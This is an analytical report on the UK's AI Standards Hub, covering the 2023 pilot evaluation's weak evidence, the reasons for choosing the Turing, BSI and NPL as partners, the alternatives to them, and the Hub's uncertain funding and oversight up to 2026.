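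Philp had promised a review once the pilot finished, and DSIT commissioned one from the consultancy Oxford Information Labs. The evaluators assessed the pilot on eight points, five about its impact and three about how the partners ran it. They used a survey of the Hub's users, 16 interviews with users, a questionnaire for DSIT and the partners, and the partners' own monitoring reports.

The review's analysis was independent, but most of its data came from organisations involved in the Hub. DSIT, which had funded the Hub, ran the survey and the interviews, and the partners wrote the monitoring reports about their own work. The evaluators decided in advance to treat any step towards the Hub's goals as positive, because six months was too short to reach them. That is fair to a new organisation, but it made an unfavourable verdict unlikely.

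The best evidence from the pilot is about its reach. By the end, the Hub had 869 user accounts, its website had drawn 15,100 visitors, and users had run more than 6,000 searches of the standards database. A forum for regulators grew from 21 people to 71, who came from 25 regulatory bodies. The forum's growth is probably the pilot's most useful result, because regulators had told the partners that they did not understand standards well enough and had no time to influence them. Some other counts do not match. The Turing reported 801 live attendees across 13 events, but the evaluators counted 1,024 at the opening alone, so the two totals must cover different things.

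The survey ran from 15 February to 15 March 2023 and drew 29 replies, equal to about 3 percent of the account holders. Not everyone answered every question. The evaluators warned that a few answers could swing the percentages and that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. Their summary still gives several percentages without the number of respondents, including that 82.4 percent thought the Hub a good place to collaborate. With no more than 29 replies, only 14 out of 17 produces that figure.

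The finding closest to the government's original aim is that 16 of 24 respondents (67 percent) agreed that the Hub was helping to give the UK AI community "an internationally recognised voice" in the development of standards. They answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and the evaluators counted any score of 6 or more as agreement, so the percentage doesn't distinguish weak agreement from strong. Even if the 24 had been a random sample of users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 82 percent.

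The report also mistakenly gives the same statement twice, the second time with 56 percent agreement among 25 people. The questionnaire contained two similar statements, one about the UK's voice in market behaviour and one about its voice in policy decisions, and the lower figure probably belongs to one of them.

A larger and cleaner survey would still not have measured influence on a standard, because respondents were giving an opinion about the UK's standing abroad. Most said their knowledge of standards had been limited or partial before they encountered the Hub. They were poorly placed to judge whether an ISO/IEC working group had listened to a British expert, though they could judge whether a training session was clear. The evaluators found that users knew little of the Hub's international work, and that DSIT and the partners were more confident of its impact than users were.

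To show that the Hub influenced a standard, the evaluators would have needed to trace how someone learned of a draft through the Hub and sent a comment to BSI's committee, how the committee took the comment to ISO and IEC, and how the text changed. They had data for the start of this process. The Hub's staff recommended that users comment on four draft standards, and users clicked through to BSI's drafts 793 times. BSI also used the Hub's events to ask newcomers for comments for ART/1. But the evaluators did not report how many people commented or whether any draft changed as a result. They also could not say what British experts, who were already active in SC 42, would have achieved without the Hub.

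A standard can take more than three years to write, as ISO/IEC 42001 did, so a six-month pilot could also have captured only a small part of the work. The partners wanted a firmer test, such as a percentage rise in British participation. Oxford Information Labs recommended that they and DSIT set targets, including for international work, and use the pilot's results as the baseline.

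## Why the Turing, BSI and NPL were chosen

No public explanation of the choice is known. In the press release of 12 January 2022, the UK government said the Turing had been "selected" to lead the pilot, but it gave no criteria, named no other candidates and did not say who had decided. Philp said he was "confirming" the choice, and Adrian Smith, the Turing's chief executive, said he was delighted that the institute had been "identified" as the Hub's home. No tender, grant notice or minutes of the decision have been found either, although the procurement and grant registers for 2021 and 2022 may hold a record. If the government paid the partners through a grant, it may not have needed a tender.

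The only reason the government gave that day for including BSI and NPL was their "world-class expertise in developing standards and research". It cited the Turing's status as the national institute, and Philp called the Turing "renowned" while the BEIS minister George Freeman called it "esteemed". The partners said more about their own qualifications. Smith said the Turing would use its "expertise and networks" to build a community around AI standards. Scott Steedman, who ran BSI's standards work, said BSI was "ideally placed to convene the AI community in the UK". NPL promised to use its measurement expertise to give people confidence in AI and the data behind it.

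Organisations write such statements to present themselves well, so the statements are weak evidence of why ministers chose those organisations. In their statements, both the Turing and BSI offered to bring the AI community together. The government gave the lead to the Turing without saying why.

### Two partners already in place

BSI and NPL were working with the government on AI standards before the Hub had a leader. In the Strategy, the government said it had established "a strategic coordination initiative" with them to look for ways to increase British engagement in global standards bodies. It gave the Hub almost the same purpose, and did not mention the Turing in connection with either the initiative or the Hub.

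This initiative may have come out of the July 2021 action plan, since a note in the Strategy links to NPL's news item about it. Under the plan, the UK government was to create a "coordination function" to connect departments with BSI, NPL, UKAS and the funding agency Innovate UK. The Better Regulation Executive, a unit of BEIS, would run it, at first through two meetings a year. The note does not prove that the two arrangements were the same, and their membership differs, since the Strategy does not name UKAS or Innovate UK.

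In either case, the government probably started with two existing partners, BSI and NPL, and added the Turing, rather than choosing all three afresh. This is an inference, but it explains why NPL, which had the least obvious connection with AI standards, was included. It leaves open why the government added the Turing and put it in charge.

### What each partner brought

The Turing had worked closely with the Office for AI. In 2019 it helped that office and the Government Digital Service write guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector. The guidance identified harms that AI systems can cause and proposed ways to counter them. By September 2021 the Turing was updating it and preparing interactive workbooks for officials, and the Strategy listed this work as a separate action. The Turing was also working with the government and regulators on a study of regulators' capacity, including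 how regulators monitor and assess products that use AI and how they deal with systems that cross sector boundaries.

The Office for AI therefore knew the Turing for its practical advice as well as its research. The Turing's work with regulators was especially useful preparation, because the Hub later ran a forum for them. These ties are the most likely reason the Turing was chosen, though nobody involved has said so.

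The Turing's weakness was in standards. It had no seat at ISO or IEC. In the press release, the government listed the institute's goals as research, applying that research to real problems, training, and shaping public debate, none of which is specifically about standards. The Turing could interest researchers and regulators in standards, but it depended on BSI to get them into a committee.

BSI could do that because it was the UK's member of ISO, IEC and the European standards bodies. Like the government, it also belonged to OCEANIS, a forum on the ethics of autonomous systems that brings together standards bodies, businesses and research institutes. Its appointment as the national standards body gave it formal but fairly loose ties to the state.

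BSI had difficulty with newcomers. In interviews for the 2023 evaluation by Oxford Information Labs, Hub users called standards development "impenetrable" to outsiders. One, from a civil society organisation, complained that standards organisations offer no induction to people faced with "very boring documents". These remarks concern standards bodies in general and come from people who had already turned to the Hub for help. But BSI and the government had conceded in the July 2021 plan that small firms struggle to stay involved.

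NPL was the partner closest to the state, since BEIS owned it. Its staff sat on more than 400 international committees and professional bodies, most relevantly those that agree how to measure things. It also had some experience of making digital evidence trustworthy. For example, it had developed a digital test rig for face masks that could produce validated data for certification and greatly reduce the need for physical tests at the end of a production line.

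The same skill would be useful for AI. A standard that requires a system to be accurate or robust needs an agreed way to measure accuracy or robustness, and to state how uncertain the result is. One of the pilot's workshops introduced this subject. In 2021, however, NPL's work on AI still lay mostly ahead. The action plan's one detailed commitment on AI was for NPL to help get measurement services "ready for artificial intelligence". Many of the hardest questions about AI, such as what counts as fair treatment, are also not about measurement.

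### The partnership as its members saw it

DSIT and the partners gave fuller reasons in 2023, when Oxford Information Labs sent them a questionnaire about the pilot. The partners credited the government with forming the partnership, so they had probably not approached ministers as a ready-made team. This makes a competition between rival teams less likely, but it does not show how officials chose these three.

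According to the evaluators, the Turing contributed research on AI and its effects on society, BSI knew how standards are made, and NPL understood measurement, including ways to measure confidence in AI. The Turing also served as the link between DSIT and the other two. DSIT called the combination "unique and valuable". It also valued the Hub's independence from government, which it thought had helped the Hub's reputation at home and abroad.

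The people who set up and ran the Hub gave these reasons for being satisfied with the partnership after six months. Officials may have had other reasons when they chose it. The survey and interviews of users did not cover the running of the pilot in enough depth to test the reasons given.

The independence was also limited. DSIT provided seed funding and strategic direction, and the partners sent it six monitoring reports in six months. The partners praised DSIT for "steering" the Hub. DSIT probably meant that experts, rather than officials, ran the Hub day to day and spoke for it in public.

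The partners' roles changed during the pilot as each learned what the others could do. This is normal in a new partnership, but it suggests the government chose the partners for their general expertise, without a detailed plan of who would do what.

The evaluators also recorded several problems. One partner and one interviewee said the legal agreements had taken longer than expected, which the evaluators attributed to the Hub's complex legal structure. This may help explain why nine months passed between the announcement and the opening, although the evaluators did not make that connection. The partners wanted to coordinate the dates of their events better. They also found more interest around London than elsewhere, and too little involvement by civil society. One suggestion was for DSIT to discuss monitoring directly with all three partners, instead of only through the Turing.

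The short horizon and the disagreement over future funding were more serious, but the choice of partners did not cause them. Any organisation with six months of funding would have struggled to plan. The slow agreements, by contrast, resulted from having three partners, and a single host could have avoided them.

### BSI alone, a place for UKAS, or a government unit

BSI was the obvious choice for a single host. Under the July 2021 plan it had already promised to do more outreach and rebuild its digital platform so people could comment on drafts more easily, and the Hub's first tasks were similar. The government could have paid BSI to do this work for AI and saved the time the partners spent on agreements with each other.

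There were good arguments against having BSI run the Hub alone. The Hub's database covers several standards bodies, and a directory run by one of them might have looked biased. The Hub also needed to reach people who did not think of themselves as interested in standards, and the Turing was better known to AI researchers. Interviewees in 2023 said that the Hub could engage more actively with the wider AI community than traditional bodies such as national standards agencies. But they were comparing the Hub with BSI as it was, without an extra £1.3 million.

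BSI also has a commercial interest, because it sells standards and certification. UKAS has granted BSI its first accreditation to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that BSI's committee helped develop. A firm that learns about the standard through the Hub may then buy a copy from BSI or pay it for an audit. During the pilot, the Hub held a workshop on the standard for certification bodies.

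No public objection to BSI's role on these grounds has come to light, nor has any reply from BSI. The partners were aware of the issue. They told the evaluators that DSIT's support had helped people see the Hub as "commercially neutral", and the evaluation includes a suggestion that the Hub openly commit to commercial neutrality. There is little evidence that BSI benefited. Users who clicked through from the Hub to BSI's website were visiting draft standards, and the evaluators reported no sales. UKAS checks a certifier's impartiality as part of accreditation, which protects the firms that BSI audits but does not address whether the Hub sends BSI customers. Having the Turing lead the Hub reduced the risk, and that may have been part of the appeal of choosing it.

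UKAS is the most noticeable absence. It had signed up to the July 2021 plan with BSI and NPL and sat on the board that oversaw it. NPL's strategy manager, Sundeep Bhandari, said in January 2022 that the Hub brought together "some of the key components" of the National Quality Infrastructure, but did not explain why UKAS was missing. The most likely reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 was then almost two years from publication, so there was little AI certification for UKAS to check. It might also have been awkward for UKAS to run a service jointly with BSI while judging BSI's certification work.

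The case for including UKAS became stronger once firms could be certified. On its website in May 2026, the AI Standards Hub included UKAS among "the organisations behind" it, but still defined itself as a partnership of the original three. UKAS's *AI Standards Hub Global Summit 2026* promoted the Hub's two-day conference in Glasgow in March 2026. The conference's themes were standards, measurement and assurance, and UKAS's expertise is in assurance.

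A unit inside government would have had no vote at ISO or IEC, where BSI holds the British seat, and would have lacked the independence that DSIT valued. But officials can influence standards at other standards bodies. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), the UK Government's first strategy for digital standards, cites an ETSI standard on the cyber security of AI, EN 304 223. The standard draws on a British code of practice, and DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre contributed heavily to it. The government is reporting its own success and does not mention the Hub, but it traces British influence on a specific text, which the 2023 evaluation of the Hub could not do.

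Officials had an advantage in cyber security, because the government employs its own specialists and already had a code to offer. They would have found it harder to recruit start-ups and charities to standards work in general. DSIT told the evaluators that the Hub's mixed membership had made it more flexible and better at outreach.

### The Turing's new priorities

The choice of the Turing as leader came under pressure in July 2025, when the Secretary of State at DSIT wrote to the chair of its trustees proposing to move the institute's focus to national security, defence and "sovereign capability", broadly a country's ability to develop and run important technology itself. According to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), a member of the Lords later asked how the government would protect the funding of the Turing's other AI research from a new cyber-defence programme. The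 minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that defence and national security was one of the Turing's three "grand challenges", alongside health and the environment. She welcomed the chair's commitment to do more on defence, but gave no guarantee for the other research and did not mention standards.

Standards work could fit under any of the three challenges, but it is not one of them. The letter also weakens DSIT's argument that the partnership gives the Hub independence from government. If a minister can press the lead partner to change its purpose, that independence depends partly on the minister's restraint. Nobody could have predicted this letter in January 2022, but officials could have foreseen that a national institute with many other duties might give standards less attention over time.

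The Hub has nevertheless continued, with the Turing still among its partners in May 2026, but its work appears to have slowed. By April 2023 it had sent out 17 newsletters and was publishing one every two weeks. The AI Standards Hub's *Newsletters* page lists only six between February 2025 and June 2026, and nothing newer had appeared by late September 2026. The slowdown began before the minister's letter, so the letter cannot be its only cause.

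In January 2026 DSIT announced that NPL would host a new Centre for AI Measurement to speed up the creation of tools for testing AI systems, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT, about eight times the Hub's seed funding, according to a companion notice on the government's procurement website, Find a Tender (2026). The centre will also coordinate knowledge sharing among people who work on AI assurance, which overlaps with the Hub's work. In 2022 NPL seemed to be the partner with the least AI experience, but it now has the clearest government mandate for work close to the Hub's subject. NPL would be a plausible successor if the Turing gave up the lead, though there is no sign that anyone has proposed this.

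### The 2025 contract and the Hub in late 2026

A second evaluation should have provided better evidence on the partnership. In August 2025 the government awarded the consultancy Europe Economics a £49,860 contract to run from 26 August to 27 February 2026 (Contracts Finder, 2025). The consultants were to examine the Hub's work from April 2023 to March 2025, the two years after the pilot, according to the contract title given in Stotles' *AI Standards Hub Evaluation (Phase 2)*. The notice repeats the four aims from 2023 almost word for word, so the government was still judging the Hub by the same goals.

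No public report from this contract has been found, so it is unclear whether Europe Economics delivered one or what it concluded. It had good reason to deliver something, because under DSIT's order form, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)*, the department would pay once it had accepted the work. A report could show whether the partners resolved their disagreement with DSIT over money and whether British participation in standards work had grown. The period under review ended four months before the minister's letter, so a report could not show how the Turing's change of direction affected the Hub.

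The Hub's sources of income since the pilot are also unclear. The Hub took part in BridgeAI, a £100 million Innovate UK programme, with a stream of work on standards, to help businesses adopt AI. When the Hub announced its involvement, it did not say whether the programme paid it. In *Shaping Tomorrow*, published in June 2026, ministers named the Hub as one way to help people overcome barriers to joining standards bodies, but gave no figure for its budget.

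The government closed DSIT, the Hub's sponsoring department, in 2026 and divided its responsibilities among DCMS, the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the UK Government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page. The government does not appear to have said publicly which of the three now supports the Hub. It may be DCMS, which backed the Hub at its announcement, or the new department, whose name suggests responsibility for business and science, the fields in which BEIS once dealt with BSI and NPL.
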